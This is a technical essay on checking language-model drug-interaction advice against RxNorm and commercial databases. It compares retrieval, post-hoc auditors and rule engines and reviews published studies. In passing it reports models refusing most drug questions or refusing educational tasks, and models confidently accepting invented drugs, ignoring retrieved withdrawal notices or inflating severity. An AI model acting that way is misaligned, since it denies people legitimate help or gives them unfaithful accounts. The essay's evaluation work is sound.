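Brand names are the most obvious obstacle. *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2024) extracted 2,271 generic drugs and 6,961 brand names for them from RxNorm, about three brands per drug. How much brand names matter depends on the drug and on who is asking. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of the mental health treatments that chatbots recommend, counted brand and generic names in their answers. Of the answers to patients that mentioned the stimulant lisdexamfetamine, 33% gave only its brand name, Vyvanse,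 compared with 8% of the answers to clinicians. For the antidepressant sertraline, only 2% of answers to patients used the brand name Zoloft alone. A checker that recognized only generic names would miss drugs more often in answers to patients than in answers to clinicians, so testing it on clinicians' questions would miss most of the problem.

RxNorm's search function can match names strictly or loosely. According to the National Library of Medicine's *findRxcuiByString* page, an exact search ignores only capitalization. A normalized search also ignores word order, punctuation and salt forms, and it expands common abbreviations. It treats "morphine sulfate" as morphine and "hctz" as hydrochlorothiazide, a diuretic. It would also drop the salts from warfarin sodium and metoprolol succinate. Ignoring the salt is usually right for finding an interaction, but metoprolol succinate is long-acting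 and metoprolol tartrate is not. The checker should therefore keep the original wording in case the claim concerns a dose or a schedule.

Misspellings need an approximate search. The examples in the National Library of Medicine's *getApproximateMatch* page include "Rantidine" for the stomach drug ranitidine, a product name with an extra word, and a shortened form of hydrochlorothiazide. Approximate matching has lower precision than normalized matching, according to the library's *Approximate Matching in the RxNorm API*.

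A checker that tolerates small spelling differences can confuse drugs with similar names. Programs often measure the distance between two words as the number of single letters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. Cook and Masala (2026), in *Trustworthy Molecular AI*, built a checker for descriptions of molecules that tolerates a distance of three when it matches the names of chemical groups. That may suit a list of 21 chemical groups, but it would be dangerous for drug names. Clarithromycin is at a distance of three from azithromycin, and so is simvastatin from pravastatin. A doctor might substitute azithromycin and pravastatin to avoid the interaction between clarithromycin and simvastatin, so a checker with the same tolerance could mistake the dangerous pair for the safer one.

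A safer rule is to try exact and normalized matching first, then accept an approximate match only if exactly one drug name is close and that drug is already on the patient's list. For example, "clarithomycin" would match clarithromycin if the patient's list included it. The checker would mark any name that still had no match as unresolved.

Some real drugs have no match. Peters, Bahr and Bodenreider (2015), in *Evaluating drug-drug interaction information in NDF-RT and DrugBank*, mapped two public interaction sources to RxNorm. They had to discard 1,379 of the 10,831 interactions in NDF-RT, a drug list from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, because 38 drugs, many of them vaccines, had no current RxNorm code. From DrugBank they lost drugs that had left the market, such as the statin cerivastatin, or that the FDA had never approved. Both sources have changed since 2015, but a checker built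 on a US list of names will still have trouble with medicines sold only outside the US.

Peters and colleagues also left out drugs applied to the skin, because interaction entries for an ingredient usually concern drugs that circulate through the whole body. A checker that identifies products only by ingredient can't make this distinction, so it applies the diclofenac tablet's warning about warfarin to diclofenac gel.

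#### Drugs that do not exist

An unmatched name can also be a sign that the drug isn't real. *What's in a Name?* (Mo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models on invented drug names, such as "dimicillin", that combine a made-up stem with a real drug-name ending. The models were more likely to accept these names as real drugs than made-up words without a drug ending. The two models most likely to accept the invented names had extra medical training.

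The researchers then examined 70 answers in which a model had treated a fictitious drug as real. About 79% contained facts about a real drug, often mixed with invented ones. Most answers that accepted a made-up name expressed no doubt. A language model used for name matching may therefore accept "dimicillin" as a penicillin. An exact RxNorm search would find no match and leave the claim unresolved. Loose matching would remove that protection, because "dimicillin" differs from "ampicillin" by only three letters.

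### Combination products and drug classes

After identifying a product, the checker has to split it into its ingredients. Vytorin, for example, contains simvastatin and another cholesterol drug, ezetimibe. If the patient's list had Vytorin in place of simvastatin, a search for Vytorin with clarithromycin might return nothing. Once Vytorin is split, the list has six ingredients, which form 15 pairs. The checker can drop the pair of simvastatin and ezetimibe because the manufacturer combined them on purpose. Peters and colleagues removed the one combination product in their reference list because sources do not represent such products consistently.

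The check needs to expand drug classes into individual drugs in both the answer and the database. Peters and colleagues used a reference list of 360 high-priority pairs, which an expert panel chose for US electronic health records and described in groups. Simvastatin with clarithromycin belongs to a group whose title mentions only statins and protease inhibitors, a class of HIV drugs. Clarithromycin appears only in the group's member list, where two statins combine with 20 other drugs to make 40 pairs. A program that expanded only the title would miss this pair, which is the most dangerous one in this patient's medication list.

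Some answers also contain claims about whole drug classes. "Macrolide antibiotics raise simvastatin levels" is true for clarithromycin and erythromycin but misleading for azithromycin, which has little effect on CYP3A4. The checker should apply such a claim only to the members that the patient takes or that the answer recommends, and return a separate verdict for each. RxNorm includes an international classification that lists the members of many classes, but Peters and colleagues found no class for 11% of the drugs from DrugBank and 14% of those from NDF-RT.

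### Looking up pairs and comparing fields

The lookup ignores the order of the drugs, so warfarin with simvastatin and simvastatin with warfarin lead to the same entry. The order matters when the checker compares mechanisms. A checker that tests only the pair would mark "Simvastatin raises clarithromycin to toxic levels" as supported, even though clarithromycin is the drug that raises simvastatin levels.

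The check first compares whether the model and the database agree that two drugs interact. If the model called a pair safe and the database grades it as one to avoid, the database contradicts the claim and the remaining fields hardly matter. Lexidrug's A rating, "no known interaction", can support a claim that two drugs are safe together and contradict a claim that they interact. If the database has no entry for the pair, the verdict is "not found" for either claim, because the editors may never have examined the pair.

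Severity and advice need a common scale. A simple one has four levels: no action, monitor, change treatment, and avoid the combination. The checker converts the database's grade and the model's wording to this scale and reports the size and direction of the gap. For example, "Never take omeprazole with warfarin" is at the top level, two steps above "monitor".

Developers could once look up interactions through the same US government service that supplies the drug names, but the National Library of Medicine discontinued the interaction features of RxNav, its drug-information browser, on January 2, 2024. Those features used data from DrugBank and an expert list of high-priority interactions. Developers now have to obtain such a source directly.

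For the example, the official US prescribing information for the five drugs, usually called the label, can serve as the reference. With a threshold of "monitor", the checker returns these results for the ten pairs:

| Pair | US labels | Model's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin + clarithromycin | Risk of serious bleeding; monitor clotting often | Interacts; monitor | Supported |
| Warfarin + simvastatin | Modest rise in the clotting test; monitor | Interacts; monitor | Supported |
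| Warfarin + omeprazole | Clotting test can rise; monitor and adjust warfarin if needed | Never combine | Contradicted: severity and advice |
| Simvastatin + clarithromycin | Contraindicated | Safe together | Contradicted: polarity; also flagged as a missed interaction |
| Metoprolol + omeprazole | No interaction listed | Dangerous | Not found |
| Clarithromycin + omeprazole | Levels of both drugs rise; an approved combination against a stomach infection | No claim | No flag: below the threshold |
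| Warfarin + metoprolol | No interaction listed | No claim | No flag |
| Simvastatin + metoprolol | No interaction listed | No claim | No flag |
| Simvastatin + omeprazole | No interaction listed | No claim | No flag |
| Clarithromycin + metoprolol | No interaction listed | No claim | No flag |

The vague sentence about the blood pressure tablet has no row, because it names no pair. Its verdict is "unresolved".

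The checker labels the invented interaction between metoprolol and omeprazole "not found" rather than "contradicted", although inventing an interaction is as wrong as falsely denying one. A pharmacist can reject the claim because metoprolol is broken down mainly by an enzyme called CYP2D6, while omeprazole chiefly inhibits a different one, CYP2C19. The checker can establish only that the reference has no entry, so its message should read "no support found for this interaction". Someone should investigate the claim before calling it false.

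### Why the checker needs two passes

The claim check tests only what the model wrote. If the model leaves out "Clarithromycin is fine with your simvastatin," the claim check finds no error in that advice, but the patient is no safer. The medication-list check still finds the pair because it looks up the patient's drugs whether or not the answer mentions them.

With a threshold of "monitor", the sets in the example are:

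- M: warfarin with clarithromycin, warfarin with simvastatin, warfarin with omeprazole, and metoprolol with omeprazole
- D: warfarin with clarithromycin, warfarin with simvastatin, warfarin with omeprazole, and simvastatin with clarithromycin

Metoprolol with omeprazole, the invented interaction, is in the model's set (M) but not the database's (D). Simvastatin with clarithromycin, the false reassurance, is in D but not M. Warfarin with omeprazole is in both sets, so only the field-by-field comparison finds the model's inflated warning about that pair.

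The threshold changes what M minus D means. If the hospital counted only pairs to avoid, D would contain only simvastatin with clarithromycin. All four of the model's warnings would then fall into M minus D, though three of them concern real interactions. The claim check should therefore search the whole database, and only the medication-list check should apply the threshold.

A list of n drugs has n(n−1)/2 pairs, because each drug pairs with n−1 others and multiplying n by n−1 counts every pair twice. Five drugs make ten pairs and 12 drugs make 66, which a computer can easily look up. Most lookups find no interaction. Peters and colleagues generated 35.5 million pairs from a year of prescriptions in the Washington, D.C., area, and DrugBank in 2014 listed an interaction for 3.3% of them.

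The medication-list check also has to include drugs that the answer recommends. If the answer recommended naproxen for the patient's aches, the most important pair would be naproxen with warfarin, but naproxen would not be on the existing list. When the answer correctly advises the patient to pause simvastatin during the antibiotic course, the check will still find that pair in the database, but it should not report the interaction as missed because the advice addresses it.

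An unresolved claim can also cause a false omission in the second pass. If the model warned about a pair in words that the checker couldn't interpret, the pair never entered M, so the checker reports it as omitted. A reviewer who sees the unresolved sentence next to the apparent omission can quickly tell whether the model gave the warning. Without a medication list, as when an anonymous user asks about a single drug, only the claim check can run.

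### Negation, conditions and vague wording

Correctly identified drugs are of little use if the checker misreads what the sentence claims about them. Small changes to the sentence about clarithromycin and simvastatin are enough to mislead a program that looks for words such as "safe", "fine" and "raises":

| Sentence | Likely reading by keyword | Actual meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Clarithromycin is not safe with simvastatin." | Safe together | They interact |
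| "Clarithromycin is fine if you stop simvastatin until you finish it." | Safe together | They interact; pause simvastatin |
| "Unlike azithromycin, clarithromycin raises simvastatin levels." | Azithromycin and simvastatin interact | Clarithromycin and simvastatin interact |
| "Your cholesterol tablet may need attention while you are on antibiotics." | No claim | Probably a warning, with neither drug named |

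Rules can catch plain negation, but conditional advice needs another field in the record for the condition, which may determine whether the claim is right. Stopping simvastatin is the standard remedy here, so a checker that ignored the condition "if simvastatin is stopped" would flag good advice as false reassurance. Other conditions involve numbers, such as FDA's limit of 10 mg of simvastatin a day with diltiazem. To test "fine at a low dose", the checker needs the patient's dose and the limit. If either is missing, it should return "unresolved".

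Vague wording causes a failure that is harder to notice. Suppose the model had written "Use caution with clarithromycin and simvastatin." The claim names the right pair and correctly warns of an interaction, but gives no severity to compare. The pseudocode above would mark it as supported and add the pair to M, which keeps the pair out of D minus M. The answer would get through both passes even though it omits the advice to avoid the combination.

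The check should count a drug pair as covered only if the model's warning is at least as strong as the database's grade. "Use caution" might be strong enough for a pair that needs monitoring, but not for a contraindicated one. Someone has to decide in advance where such phrases belong on the scale, and the check can still underrate strong advice that the model words unusually.

A blanket statement such as "Your other medicines are fine together" names no drugs, but it implies that there is no interaction in any pair the answer hasn't covered. A checker with the medication list can expand the statement into those pairs and test each one against the database.

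### Exact lookup or a language model as judge

A deterministic step always gives the same output for the same input. It can still be wrong, but anyone can repeat the error and trace it to a rule or a table. Much of the checker can work this way:

| Step | Can it be deterministic? |
|---|---|
| Split the answer into claims | For simple sentences; pronouns and conditions usually need a language model |
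| Extract polarity, severity and advice | For set phrases; free wording usually needs a language model |
| Match names to identifiers | Yes, though an approximate match needs confirmation |
| Expand products and classes | Yes, from fixed tables |
| List and look up all pairs | Yes |
| Compare coded fields | Yes |
| Compare free-text advice | Rarely |

If the medication list already has drug codes, building D requires no language model. In the medication-list check, only M, the record of the model's warnings, requires interpreting prose.

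The alternative is a model judge, a language model that checks the answer against the database entry. It handles pronouns, conditions and odd phrasing much better. Zeba and colleagues object that such judges can give different verdicts from run to run, are hard to audit and may hallucinate themselves.

Gallifant and colleagues replaced generic drug names with brand names in 726 medical exam questions, which left the correct answers unchanged. Language models' accuracy fell by 4% on average, and Llama-3-70B, one of the larger open models of 2024, dropped from 76.6% to 69.7%. When asked directly, the larger models matched brand names to their generics more than 97% of the time, so they evidently recognised the names but still answered the exam questions less reliably.

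Gallifant and colleagues suspect that the models had partly memorised the questions. They found that 99% of the test questions from one exam set and 34% from the other overlapped with a public collection of training text. The models are old now, and answering exam questions is a different task from judging interaction claims. Still, replacing every drug name with its RxNorm generic before passing the text to a model judge is a precaution that takes almost no effort.

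A reviewer also may not be able to tell from the judge's explanation what its verdict was based on. Mo and colleagues took 70 real drugs that small open models appeared to recognise mainly by the ending of the name, and asked three such models to choose each drug's definition and explain the choice. The models chose correctly in 51 to 65 cases but mentioned the ending in three at most.

That shortcut can produce the kind of error a checker is meant to catch. In one answer, the open model Olmo 3 described the antihistamine antazoline with the mechanism of naphazoline, a decongestant. *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026), a summary by Olmo's developer, Ai2, reports that the model showed little sign of drug-specific knowledge for 51 to 59% of the drugs tested and relied on the name's ending for another 12 to 18%. The version of Olmo in the study has only seven billion parameters.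 Larger models may know more about each drug, but they followed the endings more strongly than small models in the multiple-choice test with fictitious names.

A mixed design uses a language model for extraction, where it is most useful, and ordinary code for the rest. The model extracts each claim into fixed fields and copies the sentence it came from. The code confirms that the sentence occurs in the answer and that the extracted drugs appear in that sentence or in the text that a pronoun refers to. It then looks up the drugs in the database and compares the entry with the claim. The reviewer sees the sentence from the answer beside the database entry and doesn't have to trust an explanation.

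Hakim and colleagues (2025) proposed a related safeguard in *The need for guardrails with large language models in pharmacovigilance and other medical safety critical settings*. Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of drugs for harm after they reach the market. Their language model turns reports of suspected side effects into narrative text, and one guardrail compares the drug names in the report with those in the generated text to catch mismatches. Other guardrails screen out unsuitable documents and mark uncertain passages. The system was a proof of concept, and the review *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* describes the paper as a position paper.

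Such a guardrail would be valuable in an interaction checker because it could catch an extractor that turned metoprolol into metoclopramide, an anti-nausea drug, before the wrong name reached the database. But it would pass the whole example answer, including the assurance that clarithromycin is fine with simvastatin, because every drug name in the answer is correct and appears on the patient's list.

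## Should the model consult the database before answering or be checked afterwards?

The checker described so far works on a finished answer. Developers can also give the model the relevant database entries before it writes, or have ordinary code find the interactions and use the model only to explain them.

Suppose a patient on warfarin, simvastatin, metoprolol and omeprazole starts clarithromycin. If retrieval comes first, software looks up the drugs and adds their database entries, including the contraindication of simvastatin with clarithromycin, to the text the model reads. If the check comes afterwards, the model answers without the database, and the checker flags the sentence that says those two drugs are safe together. If an engine does the searching, it looks up all ten drug pairs, finds the four that need at least monitoring, and passes that fixed list to the model to put into plain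 words.

| Arrangement | Errors it can prevent | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval before the answer | Outdated, forgotten or invented facts, when the right entry reaches the model | Lookups the model never makes; entries it ignores, misreads or exaggerates |
| Check of the finished answer | Claims that contradict an entry; serious pairs the answer leaves out | Claims the checker misreads; flags that nobody acts on |
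| Engine finds, model explains | Missed and invented pairs among correctly listed drugs | A wrong or incomplete drug list; an explanation that softens or garbles the finding |

None of these arrangements can correct a mistake in the database. Developers can combine them. *Medi-Gemma* (2026) describes a decision-support system in which fixed code supplies the patient's measurements, retrieval adds clinical notes when needed, a language model writes the answer, and a rule-based verifier checks it before a clinician sees it.

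### Retrieval before the answer

Developers call this technique retrieval-augmented generation. It can fix outdated knowledge without retraining the model, but only if the fetched text contains the fact.

In *LABEL*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) measured how much that condition matters. They tested illnesses that rule out a drug, such as the muscle-weakening disease myasthenia gravis, which rules out the antibiotic ciprofloxacin. Three open models with seven or eight billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions from memory, then again with a passage from Wikipedia and research abstracts. When the passage named the illness, accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points. When the passage mentioned neither the illness nor its broader family, accuracy fell by 8.9 points, because the models more often chose "Not enough information to tell". That caution is reasonable, but a poor lookup can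 therefore suppress a warning the model would have given from memory.

Passages that named only the broader family of illnesses did not change accuracy, and the models often picked a related illness instead of the correct one. A database entry for a whole drug class could cause a similar mistake, such as a model wrongly warning about azithromycin because the entry covers macrolides.

Which part of a document the software fetches also matters. On the same set of facts, Wikipedia included 11% of the contraindications and the full FDA label 23%, but the label's "Contraindications" section included under 3%. Most of the others in the label were in the boxed warning, the precautions and the advice for special groups of patients. When the label mentioned the illness, giving these small models a passage from it raised their accuracy from 40.0% to 55.8%, so they still got 44% of such questions wrong.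 Rayeed and colleagues did not test drug interactions, which they list as future work.

Larger models also misuse what they retrieve. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 medical experts traced 200 questions from the retrieved passages to the final answers. Only 21.8% of the passages were relevant. GPT-4o cited fewer than half of the relevant passages it received, and most of the retrieved passages it did cite were irrelevant. Its share of factually correct answers fell from 68% without retrieval to 62% with it. In a later test, better search queries and a filter for irrelevant passages improved on ordinary retrieval for all nine models, but the two strongest models did no better than without retrieval.

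Some of this is a problem of searching free text. A lookup by drug code either finds an entry for a pair or doesn't, so irrelevant passages should be much rarer. But the model can still ignore the entry. In *Trust but Verify*, Osama, Amjad and colleagues (2026) gave commercial chatbots with web access a few multiple-choice questions whose expected answer was a drug no longer on the market. GPT-5.3 wrote that the drug had been withdrawn and still selected it. The format may be partly responsible, since an exam question asks for the best of four options. But ClinicalKey AI also retrieves its sources before it writes, and it inflated severity in ordinary interaction queries.

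Sometimes the model receives a summary instead of a database entry. *DrugRAG* (2025), a pipeline for pharmacy questions, gets its evidence from Medical Chat, a tool that uses another language model to condense drug references into short blocks. The answering model cannot distinguish an error in that summary from a fact in the reference.

### Database connections for AI agents

In 2026, three publishers of drug databases offered developers connections through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that gives AI programs a common way to find and use outside tools such as an interaction lookup. MCP only carries the request and the reply. Wolters Kluwer (2026) stresses in an explainer that it is neither a model nor a database.

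First Databank's MedProof MCP is the most widely available product. *FDB Launches MedProof MCP to Ground AI Agents in Clinical Drug Knowledge* (Pennic, 2026) reports its general release in April and describes it as "virtually eliminating the risk" that an AI hallucinates an interaction or a dose. Artera, whose patient-messaging platform serves more than 100 million patients, is an early adopter.

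Wolters Kluwer opened a server for its Medi-Span database to selected developers in February and says it expects the product to help improve drug decisions (Wolters Kluwer, 2026). Micromedex, from Merative, is at an earlier stage, with a limited early-access programme. Merative's *The knowledge layer imperative* argues that agents without a curated source will fill the gaps themselves, and that no amount of extra training can replace clinical editors.

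The announcements include no error rates for agents that use these servers and no patient outcomes. No one else seems to have published outcome data either. Merative's argument about curated content is plausible, and the poor coverage of contraindications in Wikipedia supports it. The claim that a connection nearly eliminates hallucination is less convincing, because it holds only if the agent uses the connection and repeats the result faithfully.

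MCP does not guarantee that the model will consult the database before answering. Artera's *MCP Explained* (2026) promises "hallucination-free answers", but the same summary lists as an advantage that MCP lets the agent decide whether to use a tool. If the agent skips the lookup because a question about cough medicine seems simple, it will answer from its training, and the user may not notice. A developer can prevent this with code that runs the lookup whenever the patient's list contains two or more drugs.

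The closest available measurements come from *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested DrugClaw, a research system that connects GPT-5-mini to 57 drug-information tools, on 3,772 questions about drugs. A model judge gave one point for a correct answer and half a point for a partly correct one. GPT-5-mini averaged 0.27 alone and 0.66 to 0.69 with DrugClaw. With ToolUniverse, another large set of tools, it averaged only 0.15 and refused 88% of the questions, compared with 74% when it had no tools. Evidently, access to more tools doesn't help if the agent fails to get answers from them.

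DrugClaw's lead is probably smaller in practice. Wang and colleagues generated the questions from the kinds of database that DrugClaw queries, which favours it over systems that search elsewhere. For some questions the correct answer was that the source had no data, so a refusal could earn full marks. The judge gave no usable verdict on 30 to 47% of DrugClaw's answers, and the averages exclude those answers. The questions cover topics such as side effects, liver damage and patents, but none of the question sets came from an interaction database.

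### An auditor after the answer

Osama and colleagues also built a system that checks answers and sends back those that fail. They tested it on 103 multiple-choice questions based on DrugBank. In each question, the most tempting answer is a drug that regulators or the manufacturer have withdrawn, or one that carries a boxed warning, the FDA's most prominent kind.

The system gives one language model several roles in turn. A router decides whether the question is medical. A "clinician" then chooses a treatment, and an extractor reduces the answer to a drug and a condition. An auditor searches the web for official notices about that drug and returns "safe" or "unsafe". If the verdict is "unsafe", the clinician chooses again with that drug excluded. After three unsuccessful retries, the system gives no recommendation.

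Five open models answered the questions alone and then inside this loop:

| Model | Unsafe answers, alone | Unsafe answers, with auditor | Chose the tempting drug, alone | Chose the tempting drug, with auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 99% | 38% | 97% | 34% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98% | 39% | 92% | 31% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 94% | 41% | 77% | 31% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 90% | 36% | 80% | 28% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 99% | 36% | 84% | 26% |

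The rate of unsafe answers is higher than the share of answers that chose the tempting drug, apparently because every definite recommendation counts as unsafe. The auditor removed more than half of the errors on either measure. However, between 37 and 42 of the 103 questions still ended in an answer counted as unsafe, even though the auditor only had to look up one drug.

Osama and colleagues don't break down these failures. Between 14% and 26% of the calls to the roles produced no usable output, which could account for some of the failures. Another possible cause is that the same model writes the answer and judges it. If it gives too little weight to a withdrawal notice when acting as clinician, it may well do the same when acting as auditor.

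The test has no questions for which "safe" is the correct answer, so a system that refused everything would have a perfect safety record. Needless refusals are a real danger because doctors routinely prescribe many drugs with boxed warnings, such as warfarin. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a medical pipeline with a compulsory drug-safety check, reports that the system refused educational tasks that only mentioned drugs. The developers then limited the check to output that a patient or clinician might act on, such as a translated prescription or a discharge handout.

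For interaction advice, the loop would need a different lookup. Its extractor passes on only one main drug and one condition, so the auditor never compares the drug with the patient's other medicines. It could reject rofecoxib, a painkiller that left the market in 2004, but would miss the interaction if the model recommended clarithromycin to someone taking simvastatin. Sending answers back for correction can also add errors. In a test on heart-disease guidelines, correction introduced 35% of the genuine errors left in the final answers, according to *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026).

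### An engine that finds the problems

PharmGraph-Auditor, a system for checking hospital prescriptions, relies less on a language model's judgement. In *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built its database by using language models to extract facts from drug documents, keeping the source text with each fact. They stored numerical limits, such as doses by kidney function, in tables, and relations, such as interactions and drug classes, in a graph (a network of linked items).

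One of their cases is a 59-year-old woman with breast cancer and tuberculosis. She takes the cancer drug abemaciclib and the antibiotic rifampin, which speeds up the enzyme CYP3A4 and can leave too little abemaciclib in the blood. The system handles a prescription like hers in four stages:

1. **Task decomposition.** A language model turns "check this prescription" into a list of specific tasks, such as checking the abemaciclib dose and looking for interactions.
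2. **Rule-generated queries.** Fixed rules write a database query for each task. No language model takes part, so the query can't refer to an invented field.
3. **Evidence selection.** A dosing query may return dozens of rules for different patients. A decision tree picks the one that matches this patient's age and kidney function. If none matches exactly, it falls back to a broader rule, and then to the standard adult dose.
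4. **Report.** A language model writes up the findings with their source text. If a rule depends on kidney function and the record has no kidney result, the report lists an "information gap" in place of a verdict.

Most systems lack anything like the information gap, and a model with no instructions for missing data will often assume a typical patient.

The design is only partly deterministic, because a language model writes both the plan and the final report. If the plan omits the interaction task, no rule will write the query. Even if the query runs, the report can misstate what it found.

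Zhu and colleagues tested the system on 100 inpatient records from one hospital. Each record had five audit points (indication, dose, contraindications, special populations and interactions), and 37 of the 500 points were true problems. They compared the system with the hospital's rule engine, which staff had maintained for more than 20 years, and with a senior pharmacist working from memory. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

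| Reviewer | Problems flagged | Correct flags | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PharmGraph-Auditor | 35 | 26 | 74.3% | 70.3% |
| Old rule engine | 48 | 25 | 52.1% | 67.6% |
| Unaided pharmacist | 17 | 17 | 100% | 45.9% |

PharmGraph-Auditor found only one more problem than the old engine, but it raised nine false alarms compared with the engine's 23. Both systems missed about a third of the problems, and the pharmacist missed more than half.

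The answer key favours the new system, PharmGraph-Auditor, because the same pharmacist created the key by reviewing the records again with the help of that system's database. If the old engine flagged a genuine problem that was missing from the database and that the pharmacist had not noticed unaided, the test counted it as a false alarm. The pharmacist's perfect precision is also less impressive because it was measured against their own key. A fair comparison needs other pharmacists who can consult several references and do not know which system raised each flag.

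The language model seems to have helped with problems involving special populations. The old engine found none of these, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to details such as frailty appearing only in free-text notes. The new system found most of them. Its weakest category was indications, where precision was 46%, partly because it flagged saline that nurses use to dilute drugs and flush lines. Its precision on interactions was perfect or nearly perfect, but that result rests on few cases, since there were only 37 problems across five categories.

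A second experiment compared structured lookup with plain retrieval. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote more than 1,000 prescriptions that broke rules in package inserts. The full system reached a precision of 79% and a recall of 95%. A language model that read the whole insert reached 58% and 76%, and one without any reference reached 39% and 52%. The comparison changed both the task planning and the form of the evidence, so it can't show which mattered more. Recall was 25 points higher on these artificial errors than on the real records, which is a reason to distrust any checker tested only on artificial errors.

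Work on medical guidelines supports the same conclusion. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) tested systems on finding recommendations that conflict when a patient has several diseases. In one system, a language model turned the guidelines into logical statements and a solver checked them for contradictions. This combination scored 0.861 on F1, which combines precision and recall, even though about 20% of the extracted statements contained errors. GPT-5 with ordinary retrieval scored 0.298.

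Some fixed components contribute more than others. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested the components of a system that plans cancer treatment from guidelines. Agreement with the reference treatment fell by 4.7 points when a language model replaced the rules that select the patient's clinical scenario, and by 15.7 points when the model received all nine guidelines instead of only the relevant one. In this system, narrowing what the model read seems to have mattered more than the method used to narrow it.

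An engine cannot reject a value that the language model inferred wrongly if the value has the correct type, as *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (2026) notes about a similar design for public services. For example, if a model reads "clarithromycin" in a referral letter but enters azithromycin, the engine receives a valid drug code, looks it up correctly and finds no contraindication with simvastatin, although clarithromycin has one.

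### Is a second lookup in the same database redundant?

Checking the model's answer against the database can catch errors even when the model has already queried the same database, because many retrieval failures have nothing to do with the database's contents. The model may skip the lookup, send only four of the patient's five drugs, or receive "contraindicated" and write "use with caution". A checker can catch all of these errors because it starts from the patient's full medication list and compares the database entries with the final wording. It adds nothing when an entry is missing or wrong, because the model and the checker then receive the same bad information.

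If a model already consults the database, the benefit of checking its answers afterwards depends almost entirely on how many of its omissions come from gaps in the database and how many are the model's own mistakes. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 answers should each warn of a serious interaction, and a model with database access leaves out 100 of the warnings. In 20 cases the database lacks the drug pair, and in the other 80 the model skipped the lookup or left out the result. A checker with the same database can't find any of the 20. If it flags 90% of the 80, 28 omissions go undetected. None of the studies above tested a checker on a model that had already queried the same interaction database, so the split in practice is unknown.

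One argument against the second check is that a larger share of its flags will be false as retrieval removes errors. In the first section's hypothetical test, precision fell from 60% to 11% when errors became ten times rarer, and good retrieval could have the same effect. Pharmacists who find nothing wrong with nine flags out of ten will soon stop reading them carefully.

On balance, a model that consults the database first is still worth checking afterwards, but the check should be narrower than for a model that answers from memory. The most valuable part is searching the patient's medication list for pairs the database marks as "avoid", because this covers the most dangerous omissions and few patients have many such pairs. The next priority is comparing the answer with the database on the polarity and severity of the pairs it mentions, since ClinicalKey AI's inflated ratings show that retrieval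 doesn't prevent severity errors. Minor differences in wording or mechanism could go into a log for later review.

The check also has to be partly independent of the model. It can use the same database, but it should take the list of drugs from the pharmacy record, not from the model's query. Otherwise, if the model left a drug out of its query, the check will miss that drug's interactions too. If the check needs a language model to read the answer, it should preferably be a different one from the model that wrote it.

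When an engine has already searched every pair of drugs, searching the same list again is redundant. The remaining risk is in the model's explanation. A simpler check can then confirm that the model's text includes every pair on the engine's list, gives advice at least as strong as the database entry for each, and adds no other pairs.

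## Which database should serve as the reference when databases disagree?

Respected databases often disagree about the same two drugs, so an answer that passes when checked against one may fail against another. The choice of database matters a great deal for almost all drug pairs, except a few hundred whose interactions are well known.

### How far respected databases differ

Fung, Kapusnik-Uner and colleagues (2017) compared First Databank, Micromedex and Multum in *Comparison of three commercial knowledge bases for detection of drug-drug interactions*. They counted pairs of clinical drugs, meaning products with a particular ingredient, strength and form, so simvastatin 20 mg and 40 mg tablets count separately. First Databank listed 1.6 million interacting pairs, Micromedex 4.5 million and Multum 4.8 million.

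Counting products gives extra weight to drugs that come in many strengths, but counting ingredients leads to nearly the same result. *Similarity and consistency assessment of three major online drug–drug interaction resources* (Kontsioti, Maskell and colleagues, 2022) counted ingredients across all of Micromedex, the British National Formulary (BNF) and the French medicines agency's Thesaurus.

Three recent comparisons started from particular patients or drugs:

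- Shareef, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, ran 130 prescriptions from a hospital in the United Arab Emirates through Micromedex, Lexicomp and the free website Drugs.com.
- Xu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A comparison of five different drug-drug interaction checkers*, looked up six common antidepressants in those three sources, Epocrates and Medscape.
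- Phan, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *Herbal medicine use disclosure, database-flagged potential herb-drug interactions*, searched four databases for the herbs and prescription drugs of Vietnamese outpatients.

| Comparison | Databases | Interacting pairs | Listed by only one | Listed by all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fung and colleagues | 3 | 8.6 million (products) | 79% | 5% |
| Kontsioti and colleagues | 3 | 121,351 | 78% | 6% |
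| Shareef and colleagues | 3 | 1,143 | 70% | 9% |
| Xu and colleagues | 5 | 1,084 to 1,206 per antidepressant | Not reported | 12 to 20% |
| Phan and colleagues | 4 | 120 | 87% | 2% |

In the Vietnamese study, 104 of the 120 pairs appeared in only one database. The exact shares are unreliable, though, because the paper's totals for the four databases (51, 33, 24 and 12 pairs) add up to 120. They should add up to more if the other 16 pairs each appeared in more than one database.

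The databases overlap much more on the most dangerous interactions. Fung and colleagues also tested the three databases against the US list of high-priority interactions. On a set of real prescriptions, each database covered 99.8 to 99.9% of the alerts the list would produce. But First Databank would have produced 25 alerts in total per 1,000 prescriptions, Multum 84 and Micromedex 145. A hospital that switched from First Databank to Micromedex would get almost six times as many alerts, with hardly any more high-priority ones.

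Even when databases list the same pair, they may grade it differently. In Shareef and colleagues' study, 107 of the pairs appeared in all three databases. Micromedex rated 65 of these as major, Drugs.com 24 and Lexicomp 17, and all three gave that rating to only ten. For the heart-rhythm drug amiodarone taken with the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, Micromedex recommends avoiding the combination, Drugs.com recommends monitoring, and Lexicomp recommends no action.

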